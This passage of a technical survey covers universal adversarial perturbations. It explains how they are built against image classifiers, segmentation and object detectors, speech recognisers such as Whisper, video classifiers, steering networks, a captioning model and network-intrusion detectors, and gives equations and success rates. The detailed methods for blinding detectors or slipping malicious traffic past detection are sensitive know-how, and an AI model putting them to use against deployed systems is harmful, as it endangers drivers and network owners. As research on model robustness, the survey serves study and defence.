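| First gradient | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
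| Second gradient | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sum of the two signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sign of the sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two separate sign steps leave entries 1 and 4 unchanged, even though these have the largest gradients. If the attacker adds the gradients first and then takes the sign, all four entries move the right way.

Larger batches would also make the gradients steadier, but the paper argues that they tend to lead to sharp peaks of the loss, where a pattern works well on the training images and less well on others. SGA therefore keeps the small batches and adds up their gradients. It repeatedly draws about ten images from a batch of 250, takes a sign step with a temporary copy of $v$, and stores the gradient. After 100 such steps on VGG-16, it discards the copy and moves the real $v$ by one sign step along the sum of the stored gradients.

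This raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 93.5% to 98.0%, or to 98.4% with momentum. It made no difference on GoogLeNet without momentum. The extra gradient computations alone don't explain the gain, because keeping the temporary copy as the new $v$, which uses just as many gradients, worked much less well.

### Making the training problem harder

AT-UAP, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, combines universal and per-image perturbations. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe it, the method first changes each training image in the direction that helps the classifier:

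$$x_i^* = \arg\min_{\|x' - x_i\|_2 \le r} L(x',\, y_i).$$

It then trains $v$ to raise the loss on these altered images. The classifier is now more certain of the original labels, so $v$ has to be stronger to change them. These per-image changes move images away from the boundary and never become part of $v$, unlike the pushes in the 2016 algorithm.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues extend this to the network in DM-UAP. For each batch, they take ten small steps that adjust the weights to lower the loss, then ten that adjust the images, and then update $v$. The next batch starts again from the original weights. The permitted adjustments grow during training, and the attack was weaker when they were large from the start. Alternating between weight and image steps gave worse results than adjusting neither.

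They compared the methods with a limit of 10. The table gives fooling rates on validation images, in per cent, and the time to compute a pattern for VGG-16.

| Method | VGG-16, 10,000 images | VGG-16, 500 images | ResNet-152, 10,000 images | ResNet-152, 500 images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 84.6 | 57.8 | 73.8 | 46.7 | – |
| Basic mini-batch training | 92.8 | 73.1 | 90.3 | 18.9 | 28 min |
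| AT-UAP | 96.7 | 90.1 | 92.1 | 80.5 | 73 min |
| SGA | 97.8 | 92.6 | 92.9 | 43.0 | 89 min |
| DM-UAP | 98.4 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 83.9 | 141 min |

With 10,000 images, the basic method comes within six points of the best result on VGG-16 and within three on ResNet-152, and it takes a fifth as long as DM-UAP. The newer methods are worth the extra time mainly when images are scarce.

Some of the gap at 500 images may come from having fewer updates. DM-UAP used batches of 125 images and made 20 passes over the data. If the basic method used the same settings, it made 1,600 updates with 10,000 images but only 80 with 500. Shafahi and colleagues compensated by making 100 passes when they had 500 images. They still found the attack much stronger once the training images outnumbered the 1,000 classes, so the lack of updates can't explain the whole gap.

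### Perturbations for chosen classes

A pattern that changes almost every label is easy to notice. If a car's camera suddenly misreads everything, someone will suspect a fault or an attack. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that a pattern affecting only certain classes would be stealthier and possibly more dangerous. Such a class-discriminative perturbation might make a classifier misread stop signs without changing its other labels.

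Mini-batch training can produce patterns that fool the classifier only on chosen classes if the loss rewards changing the label on images from those classes and keeping it on all others. A perfect attack on 10 of 1,000 equally common classes would have an overall fooling rate of only 1%, so researchers have to measure the chosen classes and the rest separately.

### Construction from a model's outputs alone

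An attacker who can only send images to a classifier and read its scores can't compute gradients, and has to estimate which changes help. Such attacks on a single image often send thousands of slightly different versions of it, which a defender can detect by looking for near-duplicates. The attack in *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) avoids these near-duplicates by sending each image only once or twice. This suits a universal perturbation because any image can supply information about the same $v$.

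Repeating a small square tile across the image reduces the number of unknowns. In the version with one query per image, the tile is 3 by 3 pixels, so the search must find 27 numbers instead of 150,528. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES draws a set of tiles from a bell-shaped distribution, tests each one on new images and ranks them by average loss. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best tiles. Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking, it tolerates the noise from testing each tile on different images.

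The version with two queries per image uses a tile of 8 by 8 pixels. It estimates the slope of the loss along a direction $z$ by adding $v + \mu z$ and $v - \mu z$ separately to the same image and dividing the difference between the two losses by $2\mu$. Averaging over many images and directions gives an approximate gradient, which is used for an ordinary sign step.

With 40,000 images and a limit of 12.75, these attacks changed the following shares of correct labels, in per cent:

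| Network | One query per image | Two queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 61.0 | 64.6 |
| VGG-16 | 67.5 | 76.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.4 | 64.1 |
| Inception-V3 | 22.0 | 45.8 |

These rates are well below those of gradient training, despite the looser limit. The procedural-noise attacks of 2018 had already worked entirely from a classifier's outputs, with even fewer unknowns, although Willmott and colleagues present these attacks as the first universal ones to do so.

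Forcing a chosen label was much harder. On ResNet-50, the version with two queries per image took 4 million queries to reach a success rate of 44% to 52%, depending on the label. The paper's summary gives 66% for ImageNet, but the only matching result in its tables is for handwritten digits. The version with one query per image reached 21% after 40 million queries. The paper mentions only 14 million extra images, so either the run reused images or one of the figures is wrong. Willmott and colleagues consider these query counts impractical for a real attack.

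In January 2026, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, applied a genetic algorithm to whole patterns instead of tiles. It keeps a population of 50 patterns and scores each one by

$$\text{fitness} = \Gamma(v) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|v\| - \varepsilon_g\big),$$

where Γ is the misclassification rate on 64 images and $\varepsilon_g$ is a size threshold that shrinks with each generation $g$. High-scoring patterns become parents. Each child takes every pixel value from one parent or the other, and the algorithm then replaces a few values at random and sets some to zero. It changes the 64 images every four generations, so that the patterns don't adapt to one batch.

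After 64 generations, the pattern lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. An earlier version of the method took 1,408 generations to lower it to 44.6%, and its pattern had a mean squared change per pixel value of 394. The new pattern's mean squared change is below 50, which corresponds to a Euclidean norm of at most about 2,700.

However, the search mainly found smaller patterns that caused about as many errors as the large random ones it started with. In the run that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the misclassification rate rose from 51.6% in the first generation to 54.7% in the last, a difference of two images out of 64. Gradient training is still far more effective when the model's weights are available. Shafahi and colleagues' pattern reduced the same architecture's accuracy to 19.8%.

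## Segmentation, detection, sound, video and other systems, 2017 to 2026

Most of the attacks described so far target classifiers that give each input a single label, so they succeed when that label changes. Other systems return a label for every pixel, a list of boxes, a sentence or a number. Attacks on these systems still use a fixed pattern $v$, but they need a new definition of success and a matching loss. Some also cannot assume, as attacks on photographs do, that every input has the same length or that each value can change independently of the others.

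### Segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, attacked one that sorts the pixels of street photographs into 19 classes, such as buildings and people. It wasn't obvious that a universal perturbation would exist for such a network, because each pixel's label depends on a large area around it. These areas overlap, so an attacker can't choose the perturbation for each pixel separately. One pattern also had to control all 524,288 labels in an image of 1,024 by 512 pixels.

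They chose a target label $t_{k,i}$ for each pixel $i$ of each training image $x_k$, and minimised the average loss over all $m$ images and all $P$ pixels:

$$L(v) = \frac{1}{mP}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{P} L_i(x_k + v,\, t_{k,i}).$$

In each of 60 rounds, the method computes the gradient of this average, takes a sign step of size 1 and clips $v$ to the limit. A step that makes the network more confident about one pixel may undo progress on another, so the method drops a pixel from the loss once its target label has a probability above 0.75. Capped losses later solved a similar problem in attacks on classifiers, where progress on one image could undo progress on another.

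In the first experiment, the target was the same street scene for every photograph. With a limit of 10, 91.0% of the pixels in 500 new images received the label found at the same position in that scene. The rate was 80.3% with a limit of 5 and 60.9% with a limit of 2. Some of these pixels would match anyway, since most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so the lower rates overstate the perturbation's effect.

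The second experiment tried to remove pedestrians from the network's output and leave everything else unchanged. The target was the network's own output for each image, with each pedestrian pixel given the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. Because pedestrians cover few pixels, weighting all pixels equally hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels. Giving pedestrian pixels a weight of 0.9999 and all others 0.0001 raised this to 92% on new images, but it lowered the share of background pixels that kept their label from 96% to 86%. Metzen and colleagues say a person who looked closely at the output would probably become suspicious.

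On the training images, the perturbation hid nearly all pedestrian pixels, so most of the failures on new images came from overfitting. A full-size pattern has about 1.6 million values, and the training set had only 1,700 photographs with pedestrians. To reduce overfitting, Metzen and colleagues computed a smaller tile and repeated it across the image. A tile of 512 by 512 pixels halves the number of free values. Each value's gradient is also averaged over both copies of the tile as well as over all images, which makes the pattern less likely to fit details found at one spot in a few training photographs. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrians in new images but damaged more of the background. The fixed-scene attack didn't need tiles, probably because it had 2,975 images and the same target for all of them.

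The fixed-scene pattern only partly carried over to another segmentation network, PSPNet. It reduced the overlap between PSPNet's output and the correct labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output's overlap with the attacker's chosen scene was only 9.5%.

The data-free method GD-UAP also works on segmentation and depth estimation, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The survey also describes an attack on image retrieval that changes which pictures a search returns. Retrieval has no class labels, so the attack disrupts the network's ranking of which images are near one another. It worked on Google Images as well as standard test sets.

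### Object detection

A detector returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence. It usually proposes many overlapping boxes for the same object and then discards the redundant ones, a step called non-maximum suppression. This redundancy makes detectors harder to attack, because if a perturbation lowers the confidence of the best box around a car, a neighbouring box that would have been discarded can replace it. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) therefore attacks a dense set of candidate boxes instead of only the top-ranked ones. A universal perturbation also has to suppress boxes almost everywhere, because objects appear in different places in each image.

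Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used a version of an earlier algorithm called U-DOS, which tries to make a detector find nothing. As in the 2016 algorithm for classifiers, it takes one image at a time and computes an addition $v_i$ to the current pattern. It chooses $v_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_{n} p_{\text{obj}}(b_n) + \|v + v_i\|,$$

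where $b_n$ runs over all the boxes detected in the perturbed image and $p_{\text{obj}}$ is the probability of the box's most likely object class. Summing over all the boxes addresses the problem of replacements.

They measured success by the share of images in which the detector still found at least one object with confidence above 0.7, and by the average number of objects it found per image. Both measures are called "blind degree", although a lower value means a blinder detector. They computed a separate perturbation for each of five object categories in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. When the perturbations were kept too small to notice, the detector missed four of the categories in most images, but it still found people.

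As the limit grew, people were hardest to hide, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. This order nearly matches how common the categories are in the training data, from 64,115 samples for people to 1,734 for stop signs. More training examples may make a category harder to hide, though Teli and Oh didn't test this. The order changed when they varied the number of optimisation steps instead of the limit, with stop signs moving from last place to second on the image-level measure.

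These perturbations cover the whole image and change each value slightly. Many attacks on detectors instead use patches, which can change a small area by any amount, or patterns printed on the objects themselves, as in the camouflage attack. Patches are easier to use in the real world because the attacker doesn't need access to the camera's output, but people can see them. Success rates for the two kinds of attack aren't comparable.

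Attacks can also slow a detector down. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes one that increases the number of boxes, so non-maximum suppression takes longer.

### Sound

A sound classifier gives a whole clip one label, so the image methods need little change. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli et al., 2019) applied the greedy 2016 algorithm to such classifiers and compared it with minimising a loss over a batch of clips. The batch method worked better when few clips were available, much as it does for images.

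Speech recognition systems output text, and almost any noise can change a letter of it. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the character error rate was above 0.5. This rate is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original transcript into the new one, divided by the length of the original. Turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" takes one edit in 13 characters, a rate of 0.08, so it doesn't count as a success.

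They kept the outer loop of the 2016 algorithm but replaced DeepFool, because a transcript has decision boundaries for every short frame of audio instead of one for the whole input. For each clip that the pattern doesn't yet disrupt, they take sign steps that raise the recogniser's training loss until the error rate passes 0.5.

Clips also vary in length. Their pattern has 150,000 samples, or about nine seconds. They trim it for shorter clips and pad the end with silence for longer ones, which leaves the part of a long clip after the pattern ends unperturbed.

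With 5,000 training clips, the pattern disrupted 89.1% of new clips on Mozilla's DeepSpeech. Its peak was on average 32 decibels below that of the speech, or about a fortieth of the amplitude. The paper compares this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and someone talking. The average error rate was 1.11. A rate above 1 requires a transcript longer than the original, so the attack often added text as well as replacing it. The same pattern disrupted 42.1% of clips on WaveNet, a recogniser with a different architecture.

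The tests behind the 89.1% figure always started the pattern at the same moment as the clip, so they don't show whether it works at other offsets. Someone playing the pattern through a loudspeaker would need it to work at any offset, because they wouldn't know when a person was going to speak.

Playing the adversarial sound before the speech, instead of on top of it, avoids both the length and the alignment problem. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) computed a single 0.64-second sound for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Played before a recording, it makes Whisper immediately output the marker that normally ends a transcript, so the transcript is empty. This worked on more than 97% of recordings. Because the sound doesn't overlap the speech, it is more like a fixed piece of text added to a language model's input than like an image perturbation.

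### Video

Many video classifiers cut a stream into short clips and label each one. An attacker who perturbs the stream with a repeating pattern of $T$ frames doesn't know where the classifier will cut. A clip might begin at frame 1 of the pattern or at frame 9, so the pattern has to work from any starting frame. The attacker can train for this by averaging the loss over all the possible shifts:

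$$\max_v \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(x + \text{shift}_s(v),\, y\big).$$

Here $\text{shift}_s$ moves the first $s$ frames of the pattern to the end. Li, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, trained a generator to produce patterns that tolerate such shifts. The patterns made the classifier mislabel more than 80% of clips of the targeted activities, while leaving its labels for most other activities unchanged. In many cases, a single perturbation repeated on every frame also worked, which removes the alignment problem because shifting such a pattern does not change it.

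A flickering perturbation makes the same small colour change to every pixel in a frame, and varies that change from frame to frame. For a 16-frame clip, the pattern has only 48 numbers, one each for red, green and blue in every frame. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) reports universal flickers, including some that need no synchronisation with the video, and a physical version of the attack that changes the lighting of a scene. A universal perturbation for video can therefore work without the fine spatial texture that image perturbations rely on.

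### Steering angles

Some driving systems use one network to turn camera images directly into a steering angle and an acceleration. Almost any perturbation changes these numbers a little, so the attacker has to decide how large a change counts as success and in which direction.

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, use the loss

$$L(v) = \frac{1}{\beta}\exp\Big(-\frac{d}{\beta}\big(m(x+v) - m(x)\big)\Big),$$

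where $m$ is the network's output and $d$ is +1 or −1 depending on the chosen direction. The loss shrinks quickly as the output moves in that direction, so frames that are already far off contribute little to the gradient. Steering and acceleration each have their own loss, and the method keeps adjusting the weights of the two so that neither falls behind.

The perturbations turned the steering by an average of 29.2° and 25.6° on two networks tested with simulated driving and a limit of 2. The average was only 3.5° on a third network, tested with real driving videos and a limit of 5. That network also receives images of the motion between frames, which the attack didn't change.

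These perturbations are universal only in a narrow sense. Each was computed from a single video of 15 to 66 frames and tested on those same frames. Consecutive frames are very similar, so the results don't show whether one pattern would work on a different street. The tests also used recorded video. In a moving car, a wrong turn would change the camera's next frames, and the network might then correct the error or make it worse.

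### Captions

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, an image-captioning model, to make it produce a word the attacker chooses. The attack changes a few squares of 16 by 16 pixels to lower the model's loss for the caption "a picture of a" followed by that word. It selects the squares that receive the most attention from the model across a batch of images. For a list of ordinary words, changing three squares produced the chosen word on 52% of test images, and changing seven did so on 94%. For offensive words, the rate with seven squares was 96%.

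Seven squares cover about 1.2% of the image, but this is a patch attack. The changes within the squares are visible, so the result doesn't show that a faint pattern could do the same. A version that spreads the changes out had to alter 20% to 35% of all pixels. The evidence is also limited to one model and 50 test images.

### Features that depend on one another

An attacker can change any pixel value in a photograph without making the image invalid, but in many other kinds of data the values have to be consistent with each other. A network-intrusion detector, for example, may receive the number of packets in a connection, its duration and the number of packets per second. If an attacker raises the count from 20 to 30 in a two-second connection, the rate has to rise from 10 to 15. A pattern that changes only the count describes an impossible connection, and a simple check would catch it.

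Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort 76 traffic features into three groups. The attacker may change five of them (the packet count and total size in each direction, and the duration). Eight others, such as the packet rates, are recalculated from these five, and the remaining 63 stay fixed. The attack succeeds only when malicious traffic passes as harmless.

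With the standard loss and a limit of 0.04, on features scaled from 0 to 1, about 40% of malicious connections passed. A different loss raised this to about 90%. This loss maximises the correlation between the activations from the perturbation alone and those from real traffic with the perturbation added, so that the perturbation dominates the result. The attack changes only the table of features and doesn't generate real packets. It also allows the totals to fall, though an attacker who needs to send a certain amount of data can't always send less.

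The 2016 algorithm can fail almost completely under rules like these. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) counted an attack as successful only if the label changed and the altered input still obeyed every rule. Its method, CAPX, looks for a short vector that meets both conditions on all the training samples. It gives each condition on each sample a weight, and raises the weights of the conditions that the current vector violates. The table shows success rates on new samples, in per cent. ConAML is an earlier method that can handle only linear rules.

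| Data | 2016 algorithm | ConAML | CAPX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Network traffic | 4.4 | 10.3 | 58.3 |
| Traffic from medical devices | 0.0 | 35.1 | 75.4 |
| Water treatment plant | 0.0 | 10.7 | 49.6 |
| Water distribution plant | 0.0 | 1.1 | 12.2 |

The range from 2.9% to 75.4% suggests that vulnerability depends heavily on the rules. Nishad and colleagues had no known rules for the two water plants, so they estimated one from the data: a weighted sum of sensor readings that stays close to zero in normal operation. The check only requires this sum to stay below a threshold, so a perturbation that lowers it always passes. A stricter check might reduce the success rates for these two plants.

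The test used only normal samples, which the attack tried to get flagged as abnormal. Such an attack would cause false alarms rather than hide an intrusion. Using only one class also makes the task easier, because a single vector doesn't have to push two classes in opposite directions, which was impossible in the toy example for the 2016 algorithm.

### Channel decoders

A channel decoder recovers a message from a noisy radio signal, using redundant bits the sender added. Neural decoders can beat classical algorithms under ordinary noise. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* tests whether they are also more fragile. An attack succeeds if the decoder gets at least one bit of a message block wrong.

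The table gives results for one code at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 decibels. Each number is the average number of blocks the decoder handles for every one it gets wrong, so lower numbers mean more errors. Both kinds of adversarial perturbation were computed on ECCT, one of the two neural decoders.

| Decoder | No attack | Random noise | Universal perturbation | Per-input perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
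| ECCT (neural) | 11,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT (neural) | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
| Min-sum (classical) | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product (classical) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

As with images, the universal perturbation does much more damage to the neural decoders than random noise of the same size. It barely affects the classical decoders, but this shows only that a pattern computed on ECCT doesn't transfer to them. A pattern computed directly on a classical decoder might cause more errors.

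The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives 200 instead of 800 for the universal perturbation on ECCT. The paper describes the perturbations as having a thousandth of the signal's energy, but its formula limits their norm to a thousandth of the signal's, which would limit their energy to a millionth. Even at a thousandth of the signal's energy, the random noise adds only about 0.5% to the noise already in the signal. Judging by ECCT's results at 5 and 6 decibels, that should raise its error rate by roughly a tenth, but the reported rate tripled. The perturbations used on the neural decoders may therefore have been larger than stated.

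The per-input perturbation did far more damage to ECCT than the universal one. This is expected, because an attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each input can also choose the universal pattern, so the best per-input attack is never weaker at the same size limit. In the driving and intrusion studies, however, the universal perturbations did better. UniAda turned the steering by 29.2° on one network, against 16.6° for a per-image attack, and the attack using the correlation loss got about 90% of malicious traffic through, against about 40% for per-input attacks. The per-input attacks in those two studies must have been far from the best possible, so beating them is weak evidence that the universal perturbations are strong.

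## Dominant labels and perturbations as features, from 2018

The new labels that a universal perturbation produces are far from evenly spread, even though the 2016 algorithm doesn't target any particular new label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with one node per ImageNet class and an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ if GoogLeNet gave most of the perturbed images of class $i$ the label $j$. The graph fell into separate groups, and within each group most arrows pointed to a single label, which they called dominant. The part of the graph shown on their conference poster consists mostly of household objects, such as wardrobe, quilt, microwave and window shade.

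They guessed that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from most images, but they did not test this.

### How many images go to one label

The graph shows only the most common destination for each class, not how many images end up there. In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) counted these images for VGG-19. The table gives the share of perturbed images that received the most common label, the share that received one of the five most common labels, and the fooling rate, all in per cent.

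| Method | Most common label | Five most common | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | 15.7 | 35.0 | 77.8 |
| GAP | 8.1 | 26.0 | 80.1 |
| NAG | 1.6 | 5.9 | 83.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 87.3 | 88.9 | 95.0 |
| *Dominant Patterns* | 92.9 | 95.5 | 97.5 |

An even spread over 1,000 classes would put 0.1% of images in each, so the 2016 pattern clearly sends images to some labels more than others. But GAP fools more images while sending at most 8.1% of them to any one label, so a universal perturbation can work without a strongly dominant label. NAG's low figures are weaker evidence for this, because its loss rewards variety and the count may combine several of its patterns.

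The 92.9% in the last row partly results from the training objective. Ye and colleagues' 2021 method optimizes for dominance by training the pattern $v$ so that the logits for $x+v$ point in the same direction as the logits for $v$ alone, whatever the image $x$.

A later method, *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022), pushes the activations just before the network's final layer away from their values for the unperturbed image, without specifying a direction. The most common label still accounted for 93% of the perturbed images on VGG-16 and VGG-19, 86% on ResNet-152, 35% on AlexNet, and between 64% and 79% on three vision transformers. All nine networks tested also gave their most common label to the perturbation on its own.

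However, the same network can have different dominant labels. On VGG-16, the 2021 method led to "sock" when trained on ImageNet photographs, "church" with photographs from COCO, and "brain coral" with artificial images. *FG-UAP* led to "brain coral" on both VGG-16 and VGG-19, whereas the 2021 method led to "common iguana" on VGG-19 with both sets of photographs. It seems that each network has several labels that could dominate, and that the loss and the training images determine which one does.

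### Why particular labels win

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used audio to test the guess that dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space. Their network sorts short clips into ten spoken commands, such as "left" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". They drew a million inputs at random from the whole input space, and the network labelled all of them "silence", but "silence" was never a dominant label. In nine of ten runs of a version of the 2016 algorithm, either "left" or "unknown" was dominant, or both were.

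Because all million samples got the same label, the other eleven labels together almost certainly fill less than a hundred-thousandth of the input space. So the guess is wrong for this network if "large" refers to volume in the whole space. It could still be right about the tiny part of the space near real recordings, which random inputs practically never reach.

Vadillo and colleagues then blocked the algorithm from stepping towards the dominant labels. When they blocked "left", "unknown" dominated in nearly every run. When they blocked both "left" and "unknown", "up" dominated in seven runs of ten, "right" in two and "go" in one. Among clips the network had classified correctly, the average fooling rate fell only slightly, from 37.9% to 33.8%.

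Their own explanation is that the network is more sensitive to the patterns of some classes than others. To test this, they started with faint noise and adjusted it until the network gave it a chosen label with high confidence, without any recording in the input. When added to real clips, these perturbations mostly produced the chosen label. Those made for "left" fooled the network on 32.6% of clips on average, and those for "unknown" on 30.3%. The other classes ranged from 16.9% to 25.5%.

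The third-strongest class in this test was "up", the same label that usually took over when "left" and "unknown" were blocked. The ranking gets the top three right even though the perturbations behind it were made without any speech, which is decent evidence for the explanation. It isn't a perfect predictor, since "stop" came fourth and never dominated.

"Brain coral", the label that VGG-16 tends to give perturbed images when the attack has no target, is also unusually easy to force. In *FG-UAP*, Ye and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' targeted attack on VGG-16 with "brain coral" and ten randomly chosen labels as targets. The targeted fooling rate was 91.4% for "brain coral" and between 24.3% and 82.3% for the others.

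None of this explains why a network should be so sensitive to brain coral. Ye and colleagues point to neural collapse, in which the final activations for all images in a class tend to gather around a common average late in training. If images in a class produce nearly identical final activations, a perturbation that fools the network on one should fool it on the rest. In support, they found that training on one image per class instead of fifty lowered the fooling rate by less than a percentage point. Neural collapse may explain why so few images are enough, but because it concerns images within a class, it doesn't explain why a single pattern moves images from hundreds of classes, such as dogs and teapots, to the same label.

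### Correlating the logits

Zhang and colleagues asked in 2020 which of the two inputs, the image or the perturbation, determines the network's output when they are added together. They recorded the full list of logits for the image alone, for the perturbation alone and for the sum. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the sum's logits and each of the other two lists:

$$\rho(a,c) = \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)(c_j - \bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j-\bar c)^2}}.$$

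Here $a_j$ and $c_j$ are the logits for class $j$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are their averages. The correlation is 1 if one list is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Take a made-up classifier with four classes:

| Input | Teapot | Cup | Dog | Sea lion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Perturbation alone | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
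| Sum | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Subtracting the averages gives (5, 1, −3, −3) for the image, (1, −2, −5, 6) for the perturbation and (2, −2, −5, 5) for the sum. For the image and the sum, the products add up to 10 − 2 + 15 − 15 = 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{44 \times 58}$ gives a correlation of 0.16. For the perturbation and the sum, the products add up to 2 + 4 + 25 + 30 = 61, and dividing by $\sqrt{66 \times 58}$ gives 0.99. The sum's logits follow the perturbation's almost exactly, and the sum is labelled "sea lion".

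Zhang and colleagues first checked the measure on ordinary photographs. They added together 1,000 random pairs and classified the sums with VGG-19. In 445 cases, the sum had the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these it was the photograph with the higher correlation. Guessing would be right about half the time. In the other 555 cases, the sum had a third label, so these cases could not be used to test the measure. Their two correlations averaged 0.63 and 0.33, closer together than the averages of 0.74 and 0.27 in the first 445 cases.

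They then replaced one photograph with a perturbation:

- **Random noise.** The image won easily. Even with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range, well above the usual size limit, its correlation with the sum was 0.91.
- **A universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion".** The perturbation won, and the image's correlation with the sum was close to zero.
- **An untargeted universal perturbation.** The perturbation won again, but less clearly.
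- **A per-image perturbation.** The image had the higher correlation, although the label changed. On its own, the perturbation's logits had little to do with the result.

They concluded that universal perturbations contain features of their own, and that "images behave like noise to them". A per-image perturbation works by combining with one particular image, and on its own contains little that the network recognizes. The conclusion also suggested that the choice of images used to train a universal perturbation hardly matters, and other photographs worked nearly as well as ImageNet.

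For the targeted pattern, part of this result follows from the training. An attacker who trains a pattern to produce "sea lion" on thousands of images will get logits that depend little on the image. But the training doesn't require the network to classify the pattern as a sea lion when there is no image. The untargeted case is more informative. Zhang and colleagues returned to it in 2021 and found that the average logits of perturbed images were roughly proportional to the logits of the untargeted pattern alone, and that the fooling rate rose during training as the pattern's influence grew.

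*Dominant Patterns* compared the activations for a perturbed image with those for the original image and for the pattern, layer by layer in VGG-19. In the first layers, the perturbed image's activations resembled those for the original image. They grew steadily more like those for the pattern, which largely dominated by the end of the convolutional layers. Ye and colleagues then kept those layers fixed and retrained the rest of the network to classify CIFAR-10's ten classes. With the same pattern added, the network classified 99.99% of the new images as "frog". So the pattern dominates the activations well before the network chooses a label, and the final layers only determine which label that is.

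### High frequencies

The average ImageNet photograph has about thirteen times the Euclidean norm of the largest pattern allowed by a maximum-norm limit of 10. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, use spatial frequencies to explain how the smaller pattern can influence the classifier's output more than the photograph does. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon. High frequencies are abrupt changes from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mostly of low and medium frequencies, while universal perturbations are rich in high ones.

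To separate the effects of frequency and magnitude, they took the content of one image within a narrow frequency band, scaled it to a chosen magnitude and added it to another image. Larger additions influenced the logits more, but frequency mattered more than magnitude, and higher frequencies had more influence.

Their comparison with steganography, the hiding of messages in other data, makes the reason clearer. One network turns a secret picture into a faint perturbation, and a second network recovers the secret after the perturbation is added to an arbitrary cover photograph. The perturbation changed each value of the cover by only 2.4 on average, and the recovered picture was off by 3.5. With random noise as the cover, the error was 98. Photographs have very little high-frequency content, so a faint high-frequency signal is easy to pick out, but noise has plenty. When the researchers instead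 divided the secret picture by ten, keeping its frequencies unchanged, the second network could recover the picture when it was given alone but not when it was added to a cover photograph.

They also trained universal perturbations with the low frequencies filtered out. The fooling rate fell from 92.6% to 92.3% on VGG-16 and from 86.7% to 78.4% on ResNet-152, with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19 in between. Universal perturbations can therefore fool these networks without low frequencies.

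Zhang and colleagues call universal attacks on most images a strictly high-frequency phenomenon, unlike per-image attacks. That is too strong as a general rule, because the universal flickers for video networks change every pixel of a frame by the same amount, which is the lowest possible spatial frequency. The claim may still hold for classifiers of still images.

### Recognisable patches and shifted patterns

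If universal perturbations contain features, people might be able to see them. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) computed targeted patterns for a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, such as bird, feline and truck. When magnified, the universal patterns contain recognisable bird and cat heads and outlines of cars, whereas per-image perturbations for the same classes look like noise.

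They then checked whether the network responds to the same parts that people notice. They cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from each pattern and tested each one separately. The patches with the highest success rates were the ones that looked most like the target class, though the researchers judged this themselves and didn't test it with other people. The rest of the pattern also contributes, since replacing the weakest patches with copies of the strongest made the attack less successful under a maximum-norm limit.

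Universal perturbations also tolerate shifts better than per-image ones. Park and colleagues shifted both kinds horizontally and vertically, wrapping them around the image edges. Per-image perturbations fell to the 10% success rate expected by chance after shifts of more than eight pixels, while universal ones stayed above chance even after much larger shifts.

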